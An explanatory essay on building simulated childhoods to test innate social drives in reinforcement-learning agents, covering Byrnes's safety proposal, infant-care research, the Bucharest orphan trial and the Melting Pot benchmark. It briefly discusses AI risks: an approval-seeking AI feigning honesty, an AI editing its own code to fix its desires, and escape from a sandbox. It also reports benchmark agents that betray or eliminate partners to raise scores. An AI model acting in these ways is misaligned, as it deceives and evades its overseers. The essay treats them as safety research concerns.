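# Designing simulated environments rich enough for artificial social development

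## What these simulations are for

A simulated environment for artificial social development is a computer-run world in which an artificial agent starts out knowing little or nothing, lives among other agents, and learns how to behave towards them. Some researchers hope to give future AI systems innate social drives modelled on human ones, such as distress at another's distress, because they expect a system that grows up with such drives to come to care about people. Nobody yet knows which drives would have that effect, or under what conditions. Simulation offers a fairly cheap way to find out, because researchers can put a proposed drive into an agent, let the agent grow up, and watch how it treats the others.

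### Reinforcement learning

Most work of this kind relies on reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it perceives or acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (a hungry simulated child sees a berry bush to its left), takes an action (it walks left), and receives a reward, which is a number the designer's code computes. Eating a berry might bring +1 and touching a thorn −1. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability, and the agent learns by adjusting the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

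The agent looks further ahead than the next berry. Its usual objective is a discounted sum of future rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. The choice of γ matters a good deal for social life. As an illustration, with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. An agent with that setting has practically no reason to befriend someone whose help it will need 1,000 steps later, unless something about the friendship is rewarding now.

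Training normally proceeds in episodes. Each episode runs for a certain number of steps, and then the environment resets, so the bushes regrow and the other agents return to their starting places. The changes to the network carry over, but the history between the agents is erased. At some point the engineers stop the learning and use the resulting policy. People, by contrast, keep learning throughout their lives without resets. Machine learning that works this way, with no separate training phase, is called continual learning.

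In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. Each agent's environment includes the others, so it keeps changing as they learn. For example, an agent may benefit from sharing food with a neighbour until the neighbour learns to take without giving back.

The learner is the agent whose development the experimenter is studying. An innate drive is a part of the learner's reward that the designer fixes before learning begins. A candidate drive is an innate social drive that someone has proposed and wants to test. The payoff is what the environment's rules give an agent for an action, apart from any innate social drive. For example, a berry is payoff, while a penalty the learner receives whenever a companion cries is a social drive.

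### Byrnes's proposal

The idea that these simulations would serve comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, and is based on his view of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online introduction to the subject, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, to a "Learning Subsystem" that learns from scratch. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "Steering Subsystem" that evolution has largely hard-wired and that supplies the rewards. According to his *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, the brain runs a variant of model-based reinforcement learning that no engineer has yet invented. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with the all-round abilities of a person; "model-based" means that the agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.) Byrnes traces all human desires,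 including compassion and the wish for justice, directly or indirectly to the reward function.

Such a reward function cannot simply reward survival and reproduction. According to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, an animal would be dead before it could learn from those outcomes. Evolution has instead built in rewards for activities that bring benefits later, such as play, exploration and social bonding. These rewards get around the discounting problem above because the friendship feels good immediately.

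One of Byrnes's own examples of a social drive is Approval Reward, which *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* illustrates with an imaginary acquaintance named Zoe. When he and Zoe are paying attention to each other and she seems to feel good, he feels good, and when she feels bad, so does he. As a result, he wants Zoe to like him and what he is doing. He pairs this with a Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. He does not trust either to work alone, because an AI with only Sympathy Reward might decide to keep everyone on a heroin drip, and an AI that wants approval might learn to look honest before it learns to be honest.

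Byrnes proposes, in a formula he calls "somewhat oversimplified", that appropriate innate social drives plus appropriate life experience give an AI with prosocial goals and values. The drives need not be exact copies of human ones. He thinks the brain circuits behind compassion and spite are separable, so programmers could strengthen one and weaken the other, though he expects side effects.

Many plans for safe AI begin from a description of what the AI should want. In this approach, the designers would instead know the AI's drives and experiences, and would have to trust the values these produced. They can't simply point to how humans turn out, because the AI won't resemble a human in every respect. It will probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, its copy of the human drives will be imperfect, and its simulated neurons may outnumber those in a human brain many times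 over. The designers therefore need to understand how particular drives combine with particular experiences to form moral intuitions. Byrnes says the textbook on this has yet to be written, and simulated childhoods are one way to gather material for it.

Much of the neuroscience is still conjecture. The *Asterisk* essay cites a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues catalogued the cell types in the mouse brain. They found a disproportionate number in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put species-specific instructions. The essay also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. These findings are decent evidence that mice have hard-wired social drives, but they are far from explaining human compassion. Byrnes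 also expects that today's language models will not scale to general intelligence and that developers will converge on a brain-like design that learns continually. If he is wrong, the essay concedes, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

### The loving family and its critics

Byrnes argues that raising an AI in a loving human family wouldn't be enough, because the effect of an upbringing depends on what is being raised. People often suggest this approach when they first hear about the problem. He replies that people occasionally raise wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm boundaries, and that somebody often ends up losing a limb.

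Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, calls the underlying mistake the Detached Lever Fallacy. The name comes from a television plot in which a crew captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, finds the lever that activates this ability, and takes it home, after which their own ship can do it too. He argues that a kind upbringing is such a lever. People notice upbringing because it varies from one family to the next, but they easily overlook the machinery in the child that responds to it, because every child has it.

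The joke rests on an argument from biology that a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a cold sensor connected to the coat. Returning kindness for kindness is also conditional, so an AI that became kind because its parents were kind would need more built-in structure than an AI that was kind regardless. The response also doesn't have to copy the input. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages go on to speak a true language with a grammar that the jumble lacked. When a reader asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on how it was raised, Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the way it depended on its upbringing would be determined by how the programmers had built the young AI.

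*Endogenous alignment* applies the same idea to ordinary parenting. Adults teach a one-year-old to say "please" and not to hit, mostly through rewards and punishments. This works because children have instincts that make them teachable.

All this is strong evidence against relying on upbringing alone, but weaker evidence against a plan that includes the innate machinery. Even unconditional niceness, which Yudkowsky says would be easier to program, would be difficult to build into a brain-like learner. Programmers can't write a reward function in advance that refers to a colleague or a promise, because the learner forms those concepts later, in a shape they can't foresee. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes's suggested solution, as *Asterisk* describes it, is a large set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict what some part of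 the hard-wired system is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when it detects slight danger while basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. As the child grows, the circuit that predicts laughter learns to recognize more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, until eventually the adult laughs at a joke. The innate part therefore needs experience to develop beyond responses to simple situations like tickling.

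In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues put forward a more careful version of the family idea for AI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They suggested that basic drives which promote social interaction may be essential to such an AI's mental abilities, as well as a focus for making it friendly. They would first reverse-engineer the human social instincts and install them, and only then hand the AI to a loving family. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an essay he entered in a prize competition, Jilk again wanted AI "educated and reared much like a human child".

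Byrnes thinks this would probably work, but he doubts that it is necessary or the best option, partly because a fast-running AI would spend most of its training time waiting for people to respond. He also speculates that social learning comes mainly from watching people, with direct interaction as "icing on the cake", in which case videos could supply much of an upbringing. Anyone building a simulated world has to take a position on this, because if Byrnes is wrong, the other characters must respond to the learner in detail, not just be convincing to watch.

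### Whether childhood lasts

Byrnes includes life experience in his formula, but argues that the childhood part of it may matter little because of continual learning. Parents often succeed in shaping a child's behaviour while the child lives at home. Then the child moves to a distant city and over the years finds that quite different habits and beliefs suit it better. An AI that never stops learning would likewise settle into whatever suits its drives and the real world, which its designers can't choose. Byrnes says that, as a starting point, one should mostly forget about the childhood environment.

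Byrnes then qualifies this. People who grow up in very different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life, and feral children and the Romanian orphanages show what extreme deprivation can do. Settling down also takes time, and Byrnes expects an AI to take irreversible actions quickly, perhaps while it still has its childhood desires. For example, it could edit its own code to make those desires permanent, which humans have much less scope to do. An AI's childhood might also be stranger than any human's.

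The two halves of this view are compatible if treated as claims about speed. Upbringing matters to the extent that something consequential happens before later experience erases its effects. Suppose that two learners have the same drives but different childhoods, and that the resulting difference in their behaviour halves with every 100,000 steps of adult life. An experimenter who stops after 50,000 adult steps will find about 71% of the difference remaining and conclude that upbringing has lasting effects, but after 500,000 steps only about 3% will remain.

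A test of a candidate drive has to follow the learner well past childhood. The caregivers (the partners that feed, protect, soothe or teach it) must eventually stop supervising, and the learner must go on learning in a world whose rewards differ from those of childhood. The common practice of freezing the policy before testing is unsuitable because a frozen policy cannot drift. An experimenter could raise some learners with the drive and some without, give half of each group a warm childhood and half a harsh one, and release them all into the same kind of adult world. If learners with the same drive become alike over time whatever their upbringing, then childhood has no lasting effect, at least in that world. If they remain different, the experimenter can search their histories for the early choice that made the difference. For that to be possible, the world must contain some choices that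 nobody can undo.

### What a sandbox test can add

A sandbox is a sealed computing environment that prevents a program from doing harm outside it. Byrnes favours testing an AI in one before any release and expects this to yield useful evidence, but he doubts that it would be sufficient, even combined with tools for inspecting the AI's internal workings. The problem is again continual learning, because the same starting code may develop into a well-behaved agent in the sandbox and then into a dangerous one when someone runs it afresh with access to the real world.

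Jacob Cannell takes a more hopeful view. He proposes testing AI designs in simulated worlds whose inhabitants do not know they are in a simulation, and suggests that such worlds could do for alignment what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did for image recognition. ImageNet let researchers see which designs were better, though somebody still had to invent them. A simulated world would test whether a design produces aligned agents at all, so it would not have to contain every threat that an AI might later meet.

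The comparison holds up to a point. ImageNet's photographs were much like the ones people wanted a program to recognise, and mistakes did little harm. A sandbox differs from the real world in ways that may matter. Sceptics of the hopeful view also worry about how much computing power a sufficiently realistic world would need, and whether an AI could break out of it. Both camps would still run the tests, and they disagree mainly about how much confidence a pass should give. A failure is easier to interpret. If a drive leaves an AI indifferent to others after a simulated childhood, that is a reason to drop or change the drive, provided the simulation was a fair test of it.

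### A fair chance for a drive

Songbirds, *Asterisk*'s example of an animal that teaches itself, show what a fair chance involves. A young bird listens to an experienced tutor and memorises the song. It then practises thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song or moved further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and the bird performs the song as it currently knows it.

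A simulation of this bird could test whether its innate tendency to copy a tutor works as described. If the simulated world has no tutor, the bird will have nothing to copy and will seem to lack the tendency. If there is a tutor but never a mate, the switch from practice to performance will not appear. If the run allows only fifty attempts, the song will be poor however good the bird's learning mechanism is.

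Social drives place similar requirements on the simulated world. Approval Reward works only if the learner can tell that a partner is attending to it and how the partner feels. The partners therefore need some inner state that can be good or bad and some way of showing it, and the learner needs innate detectors for those cues.

The simulation must also include situations where the social drive changes what the learner does. Suppose a learner loses 1 unit of reward by giving away a berry, and its neighbour always gives back something worth 2. A learner with no social drive will come to share, so its sharing is not evidence of one. If the neighbour can't reciprocate, that learner loses 1 each time and stops. A learner that is penalised 3 whenever it leaves the neighbour hungry still does better by sharing, because it gives up 1 to avoid losing 3. If every neighbour reciprocated, both learners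 would share, and running the experiment longer would not distinguish them.

Time is probably the easiest of these to underestimate. If Byrnes is right, much of the effect of social drives depends on concepts that the learner has yet to form. A child, for example, laughs at being tickled years before it understands a joke. If a run ends while the learner is still working out how to find food, researchers can't tell whether a social drive is ineffective or the learner just hasn't formed the concepts it depends on.

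## What a human childhood supplies

A childhood of 18 years, at about 14 waking hours a day, contains about 92,000 waking hours, or 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds. A simulated learner that chose an action ten times a second would need 3.3 × 10⁹ steps to cover that time. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since babies sleep far more than teenagers and nobody knows how many decisions a child makes each second. At one decision a second, the total would be 3.3 × 10⁸ steps.

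The step rate also changes the effect of the discount factor. At ten steps a second, the γ of 0.99 from the earlier illustration cuts a reward ten seconds away to 37% of its value. For a reward one waking day away (504,000 steps) to keep 37% of its value, γ would have to be about 0.999998. If a designer makes decisions more frequent for realism without raising γ, the learner becomes more short-sighted.

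### Faces, hands and speech

Much of what researchers know about an infant's surroundings comes from small cameras that infants wear on their heads at home. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) describes one collection, for which researchers asked the parents of 100 children aged three weeks to 24 months to record six to eight hours of daily life with no experimenter in the house. The camera sits low on the forehead and captures roughly what the child is looking at, because about 80% of children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture.

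These recordings cover a tiny part of a childhood. The SAYCam collection followed three infants from about 6 to 32 months of age for roughly two hours a week, or about 2% of a 98-hour waking week. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) puts SAYCam's total at 478 hours. BabyView, a newer collection, has over 800 hours from 31 children according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), or about 26 hours per child. Samples of this size can show how often a child sees a face, but they are much less useful for studying rare events, such as a serious quarrel or a death in the family, which may matter a great deal for social development.

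Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015) analysed over 72,000 images from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*. The youngest had a face in view for 15 minutes of every waking hour, and the oldest for 5. The faces belonged to a few people, were close to the child and usually showed both eyes. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that two-year-olds have some part of a person in view as often as newborns do, but see mostly hands. In over 85% of the images with hands, the hands are handling an object.

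In a simulation, a caregiver's face might be in view for a quarter of the learner's waking steps at first and about 8% later, while the caregiver's hands appear more and more often. The exact decline is uncertain because it depends partly on where the camera points. *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* used a camera with a taller field of view and found different age trends in the top, middle and bottom of the picture.

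The usual tool for measuring speech is LENA, a recorder that fits into a pocket in the child's clothes and runs all day. Its software sorts the sound into categories such as adult speech, the child's own voice, other children and television. As *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* explains, it also estimates how many words adults spoke within about ten feet of the child. It counts conversational turns too, in which an adult and the child vocalise within five seconds of each other. The software matched human transcribers on 82% of adult speech and 76% of the child's vocalisations. According to *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China*, LENA's adult word counts in Mandarin correlated at 0.73 with human counts, and its turn counts agreed less closely.

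The word count includes words that adults say to each other within the child's earshot. A turn requires somebody to answer the child, or the child to answer somebody. In a community where adults seldom address infants, a child could therefore have a high word count and very few turns. A designer could match the number of words by playing the learner a radio, but this would supply no turns.

The meaning of the words is harder to recover from the recordings. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) used 325 hours of BabyView speech from 19 children, and the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 35%. Such transcripts would be very noisy training data for simulated caregivers.

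### Who looks after the child

Cultures differ in who cares for infants, and these differences help a designer see which arrangements are optional. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared two hunter-gatherer populations that anthropologists had long treated as opposites. The !Xun of Namibia had a reputation for intensive mothering, and the Baka of Cameroon for shared infant care. Observers followed 40 children under five for a total of 504 hours and recorded whether a behaviour occurred at any point in each 30-second interval.

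| Share of intervals in which it occurred | !Xun, under 30 months | !Xun, 30–59 months | Baka, under 30 months | Baka, 30–59 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother holds the child | 27% | 1% | 28% | 4% |
| Anyone else holds the child | 15% | 1% | 24% | 5% |
| An older child or adolescent holds the child | 13% | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Mother breastfeeds | 6% | 0% | 13% | 1% |

These figures somewhat overstate the time involved, because two seconds of holding count as a whole interval. Mothers in the two groups held their children equally often, but the groups differed in how much other people held the children. Much of this other holding was done by people who were not yet adults.

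As children grow, they spend more time with playmates and no adult. Before their first birthday, !Xun and Baka children spent almost no time in child-only groups. Between 30 and 59 months, the !Xun children did so in 61% of intervals and the Baka children in 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These child-only groups mixed ages, and children had many possible playmates. Two camps of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin, had 26 children among 60 people and 24 among 43, according to *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo*.

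*Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (2023) examined the quality of care. Observers followed 18 children under five for 12 hours each. When a child cried, somebody almost always came quickly and comforted it, and nobody scolded. People other than the mother supplied 40–50% of the care, whether the observers counted responses to crying, physical contact, active care or being near. Each child had many such helpers, but a few gave most of the help.

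*Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (Chaudhary, Page and colleagues, 2024) reports data from wearable sensors that logged who was near whom for five to nine days. Everyone wore them in several BaYaka camps and in camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines. Mothers accounted for only 21–22% of the close contact of children under four. Siblings made up about 30% of the remaining contact, and unrelated campmates another 30%. A designer who had only these data might underestimate the mother's role, because the sensors can't distinguish a person feeding a baby from one mending a net beside it. The observers, who could, credited mothers with at least half the care.

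These studies show that societies divide childcare quite differently among mothers, siblings and neighbours, so a simulation need not copy the Western nuclear family. In all of these societies, though, someone familiar is nearly always close enough to respond to the child. None of the studies measured how the children turned out.

### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

To learn which inputs a child needs, researchers have to find children who lacked them. Romanian institutions fed and housed abandoned children but gave them very little individual care. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes the usual conditions in such institutions: many children for each caregiver, rigid schedules, long periods alone and little engagement when an adult was present. Unlike Byrnes's wolves and chimpanzees, which received a human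 upbringing without having human instincts, these children had the instincts but lacked much of the upbringing.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) describes how the project team screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The team then drew slips of paper from a hat to assign 68 of the remaining 136 to foster care and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution. Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest at the time, so the team recruited 56 families and supported them until the children were 54 months old. The authorities made all later decisions about where children lived, and the team kept no child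 in an institution for the sake of the study.

The team first measured attachment, a child's selective tie to a particular caregiver, which infants usually form by 7 to 9 months. In the standard test, the Strange Situation, a caregiver and a stranger come and go while observers note whom the child seeks out and how it reacts. *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment* (Fox, Nelson and Zeanah, 2017) reports that all the comparison children from ordinary Bucharest families had fully formed attachments, compared with 3% of the children in institutions. The other children in institutions had incomplete or abnormal attachments, or none. By 42 months, 49.2% of the children assigned to foster care had a secure attachment, compared with 17.5% of those assigned to care as usual.

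At 54 months, the team ran a simpler test in which a stranger came to the door and, with the caregiver's prior agreement, asked the child to go off with her. Children who had lived in institutions went more often than children who had not, and the foster children fell between the care-as-usual and community groups. This indiscriminate friendliness is a recognised disorder, and it improved less with foster care than the opposite problem, in which a child withdraws and seeks comfort from nobody. An experimenter who scores simulated learners only on how readily they approach others is using a measure that would rate some of these children as the most sociable in the study.

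Children who moved from institutions to foster care earlier generally did better, but the age that mattered depended on the outcome. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) lists the age before which placement had its greatest effect: 12 months for repetitive movements such as rocking, 15 months for language, 20 months for teacher-rated social skills at age eight, and 24 months for secure attachment. Foster care also reduced psychiatric symptoms and improved competence with peers, with no sign of an age limit. It did little for attention-deficit disorder, and institutional care did not seem to have harmed children's ability to recognize faces and emotions.

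The 2023 analysis combined 7,088 observations from 130 of the children, up to age 16–18. Children assigned to foster care scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on IQ, 0.28 higher on physical growth, and 0.25 lower on five kinds of psychiatric symptoms than those assigned to care as usual. The largest effects were on IQ and on disorders of attachment. These numbers probably understate the difference between a family and an institution, because the analysis compares the children by their original random assignment, and many later moved. By age 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved into family care, and by the last assessment 37 of 65 foster children had left their original foster family.

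The benefits were about as large in adolescence as in early childhood. This counts against any strong version of the view that continual learning erases the effects of childhood, although Byrnes himself makes an exception for deprivation this extreme. The effects of timing were less durable. Children placed before 24 months had higher IQs at four and a half than those placed later, but the difference had gone by age eight. Testing learners in a simulation only once would reveal one of these patterns and miss the other.

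### What the trial cannot separate

Moving to a foster family changed almost everything at once. The child got fewer carers, more attention, a less rigid day, new toys and a home. The trial shows that these changes together matter and that food and shelter are not enough without them, but it can't show which of the changes made the difference. The institutions were full of other children, whose company was evidently no substitute for a caregiver.

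BaYaka infants also have many caregivers, so the number of caregivers was probably not what harmed the Romanian children. Unlike the BaYaka, the institutions lacked a high ratio of adults to children and a few familiar adults who provided most of the care. Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues (2005) found in *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* that, within the institutions, children who received better care had formed stronger attachments. That result is only a correlation, and appealing children may attract better care.

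Animal experiments can change one factor at a time. In studies that Nelson and colleagues review, researchers removed rhesus monkey mothers from their groups and left the infants with the other monkeys. The infants developed severe social abnormalities, which were worse the earlier they lost their mothers. In another study, bonnet macaque mothers had plentiful, scarce or unpredictable resources, and unpredictability, rather than scarcity, made their infants more emotional. Both findings suggest that a dependable caregiver is the key factor, though results from monkeys may not apply to people.

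The timing results are weaker than the main result because the study randomly assigned which children got a family, but not the age at which they got one. The children had also entered institutions at or soon after birth, so a child placed at 26 months had both started family life later and spent longer without it than a child placed earlier. A simulation can in principle separate the effects of age and duration by depriving one learner of care during its first simulated year and another for just as long during its third.

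The English and Romanian Adoptees study, which followed 165 other Romanian children whom British families had adopted from institutions, suggests an earlier cutoff. According to Nelson and colleagues, nearly all the lasting problems that seemed specific to deprivation, including indiscriminate friendliness and autistic-like behaviour, occurred in children adopted after six months of age. The Bucharest trial could not have detected such a threshold, since its youngest foster child was nearly seven months old at placement. However, the adoptive parents did not choose children at random. Recovery varied a good deal. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that psychological therapy and special schooling were associated with improvement into young adulthood.

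### Expected inputs and local ones

Developmental scientists distinguish two ways in which experience shapes the brain. In experience-expectant learning, the brain relies on input that practically every member of the species receives, and development goes wrong without it. Vision is the classic case. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of a young cat, the other eye took over part of the brain area that the covered eye would normally have used. In experience-dependent learning, the brain stores whatever the individual happens to encounter, such as the way to a particular river or how to spearfish, and a child who never learns these things can still develop normally.

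A child needs to take part in some language early on, but which language depends on where the child lives. To form attachments, infants everywhere seem to need a dependable caregiver, though who that is varies. The input that development relies on often has to arrive within a certain window. Nelson and colleagues call the window a critical period if missing it does permanent damage, and a sensitive period if recovery is possible but difficult. They think most of the human findings, including those on attachment, concern sensitive periods.

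Comparing cultures is a rough way to sort inputs into the two kinds. If children in some culture grow up normally without an input, it is not essential. But an input found in every culture may not be essential either. For example, every infant sees people all day because no infant can safely be left alone, and this would be true even if seeing people did nothing for its development.

An artificial learner has only the expectations that its designers give it, deliberately or not. An ordinary neural network may have no sensitive period, or one that is a side effect of how its learning rate falls. So designers can't simply take a list of things to simulate from the human evidence. They also have to work out which inputs the candidate drive relies on. Approval Reward, for example, relies on partners with detectable feelings (an expected input) but not on rivers (a local one).

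### What to build first

The top ingredients in this ranking are the ones whose absence would most undermine a test of a social drive, as far as we can tell from the human evidence. The order of the lower items is a matter of judgement.

1. A few familiar caregivers who respond quickly to distress. This has the best support, from a randomised trial, although the trial changed much else as well.
2. Care from the beginning of the learner's life. The Bucharest and adoption studies agree that earlier is better and disagree about the deadline. The first two years, which cover every sensitive period in the Bucharest list, make up a ninth of an 18-year childhood, or roughly 370 million of the 3.3 billion steps.
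3. The same caregivers over time. The evidence is the work on monkeys and a correlation in Bucharest between staying with one foster family and doing better.
4. Replies to what the learner does, including conversation once it can talk. Language had one of the earliest deadlines in Bucharest, but no study here varied replies separately from the rest of care.
5. Physical contact. Infants in every population described above get a lot of it, and Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys are the usual evidence that it matters in itself.
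6. Other children of various ages, hardly at all in the first year and for perhaps half the day by the age of four. Bucharest shows that they can't replace caregivers. Whether caregivers can replace them is unknown.
7. Younger children to look after. Chaudhary and colleagues counted everyone over four as a possible carer, because they had seen children go from receiving care to giving it within a year, usually when a sibling was born. A test of whether a learner comes to care for dependents should probably let it start this early, though the evidence is purely observational.
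8. Detailed faces. Infants see many, but the Romanian children learned to read faces and emotions in spite of their surroundings, so a fairly thin supply may do. A drive that detects feelings from faces would move this item much higher.
9. Particular relatives and local customs. Grandmothers accounted for 8% of BaYaka children's contact with people other than their mothers and 2% of Agta children's. Baka women sometimes breastfeed one another's babies, and !Xun custom forbids it. A designer can settle such details by convenience, unless the candidate drive depends on kinship.

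## Choosing a multi-agent platform to build on

A designer who wants to supply these things can start from one of the many environments that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have published, which include working code for moving, eating and meeting other agents. The researchers built most of them to compare learning algorithms, so none provides anything close to a childhood. The choice depends mainly on which environment's gaps are easiest to fill.

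### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is a suite of small video-game worlds from Google DeepMind for testing how trained agents get on with partners they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the design as substrate + background population = scenario. The substrate is the world and its rules. The world is a two-dimensional grid, and each agent usually sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, mostly in front of it. The background population is a set of previously trained partners, some of whom join the agents under test in each scenario.

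A research team first trains a group of agents, the focal population, in the substrate for as long as it likes and by any method. During training, these agents learn the map and the rules but never meet the background population, which the suite's designers train separately. The designers might reward a background agent for every patch of river it cleans, or join several learned behaviours with a short script such as "clean if others are cleaning". The two populations then play together, with the focal agents' policies frozen.

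A scenario is in resident mode when the tested agents are the majority, and it shows whether their social conventions survive when a few agents that behave unusually join them. In visitor mode, the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in with the group already there.

The score is the average return per tested agent. If m tested agents take part and agent i collects a total reward of Rᵢ over the episode, then

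score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

The score excludes the strangers' rewards. To compare scores across games, Leibo and colleagues rescale them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly in the test scenario.

The first release of Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged it, and the package page lists over 50 substrates and over 256 scenarios. The second version also lets players have roles with different abilities, as in Daycare, where a child depends on a parent.

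### An orchard and a dirty river

Clean Up is one of the most widely used substrates. Seven players share an orchard and a river, and each apple a player eats gives it a reward of +1. The river gets dirtier at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as pollution rises, and stop growing once it passes a certain level. A player can clean the water just in front of it, but it has to leave the orchard and gets no reward for cleaning. Players can also zap one another, which removes the victim from the game for 50 steps.

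Suppose that a player gives up 5 apples it could have eaten to clean the river, and that the cleaner river yields 14 extra apples, which the seven players share equally. The player who cleaned is 3 apples worse off, and the other six are 12 better off between them. A selfish learner therefore stays in the orchard. If the learner also has a drive that adds the others' apples, multiplied by a coupling weight w, to its own reward, it gains by cleaning when 12w is more than 3, or w is more than 0.25.

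That sum ignores the discount factor. The agents in both Melting Pot papers used γ = 0.99, so if the extra apples arrive 100 steps after the cleaning, each counts as 0.37 of an apple. The learner still gives up 5 apples now, but it values its own share of the extra apples at 0.73 and the others' share at 4.39, so it needs a w of about 0.97. An experimenter who tried w = 0.5 would see no cleaning and might wrongly conclude that the drive was useless.

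Some of the strangers in Clean Up clean nearly all the time, some only eat, and others alternate between the two or clean only if enough other players are doing so. A group of tested agents that relied on one member to do all the cleaning may fail here, because the test draws agents from the group at random.

### What agents have done in Melting Pot

Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent for a billion steps on each substrate. They also trained "prosocial" versions whose reward was the average for the whole group, equivalent to a coupling weight of 1. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones, except in Clean Up, where only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. In some other games, the prosocial agents had trained only with cooperators, so they learned only to cooperate and were exploited by unfamiliar agents that defected. This is useful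 early evidence about a very crude social drive, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the drive or the training with only cooperators contributed more to the low scores.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the exercise on the larger suite, with three training runs per substrate, and again found that prosocial agents did worse overall. But the simplest of the three learning algorithms, which had come last in 2021, now came first, probably because the team had added a component that rescales rewards during learning. Differences between algorithms can therefore come from engineering details unrelated to social behaviour.

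The rescaled scores can also mislead. In Coins, a player can pick up coins at the other player's expense. None of the algorithms learned to cooperate, but their scores looked good because the random agent did so badly. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones by staying out of the way of the competent strangers. Agapiou and colleagues spotted the problem in Coins by watching the agents play, which is a sensible precaution with any result from this suite.

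Researchers still use these worlds to compare algorithms. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports Clean Up returns of 84.4 and 86.2 for two standard methods and 100 for the best version of its own method. The scale appears to run from the worst method in the comparison to the best, so a score of 100 doesn't mean solving Clean Up, and these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

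### Kind agents and shrewd ones

Melting Pot's main drawback for testing a social drive is that its score measures how much reward the tested agents collect among strangers. An agent can collect a lot by being either kind or shrewd.

In one Clean Up scenario, three tested agents join four altruists who do almost nothing but clean. According to Leibo and colleagues, the tested agents should eat apples and let the altruists work. Agapiou and colleagues point out that this is also the best way to raise the group's total reward, because the altruists rarely eat. A kind agent and a selfish one would both stay in the orchard, so this scenario can't be used to distinguish them.

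Other scenarios favour the selfish agent outright. In a version of Chicken, where two aggressive players both do badly, a visitor to a peaceful population does best by being aggressive. In another scenario, partners cooperate until someone betrays them, then never cooperate again. Leibo and colleagues suggest cooperating until near the end of the episode, then betraying them when it is too late for them to retaliate. An agent with a strong aversion to hurting its partners would lose points in both.

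*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which over 600 participants, in more than 100 teams, tried to raise this score on four substrates, including Clean Up. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen, and eight beat the best earlier baseline. The winning entry consisted of different hand-written rules for each substrate, including rules for telling teammates from strangers and finding the shortest path to a goal.

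The organisers wanted agents that achieve their goals in ways that also benefit others, but they found that high-scoring teams often left the strangers with poor returns. The problem was worst among the hand-written entries. In one recording, two tested agents eliminate the only stranger and then divide the territory peacefully between themselves.

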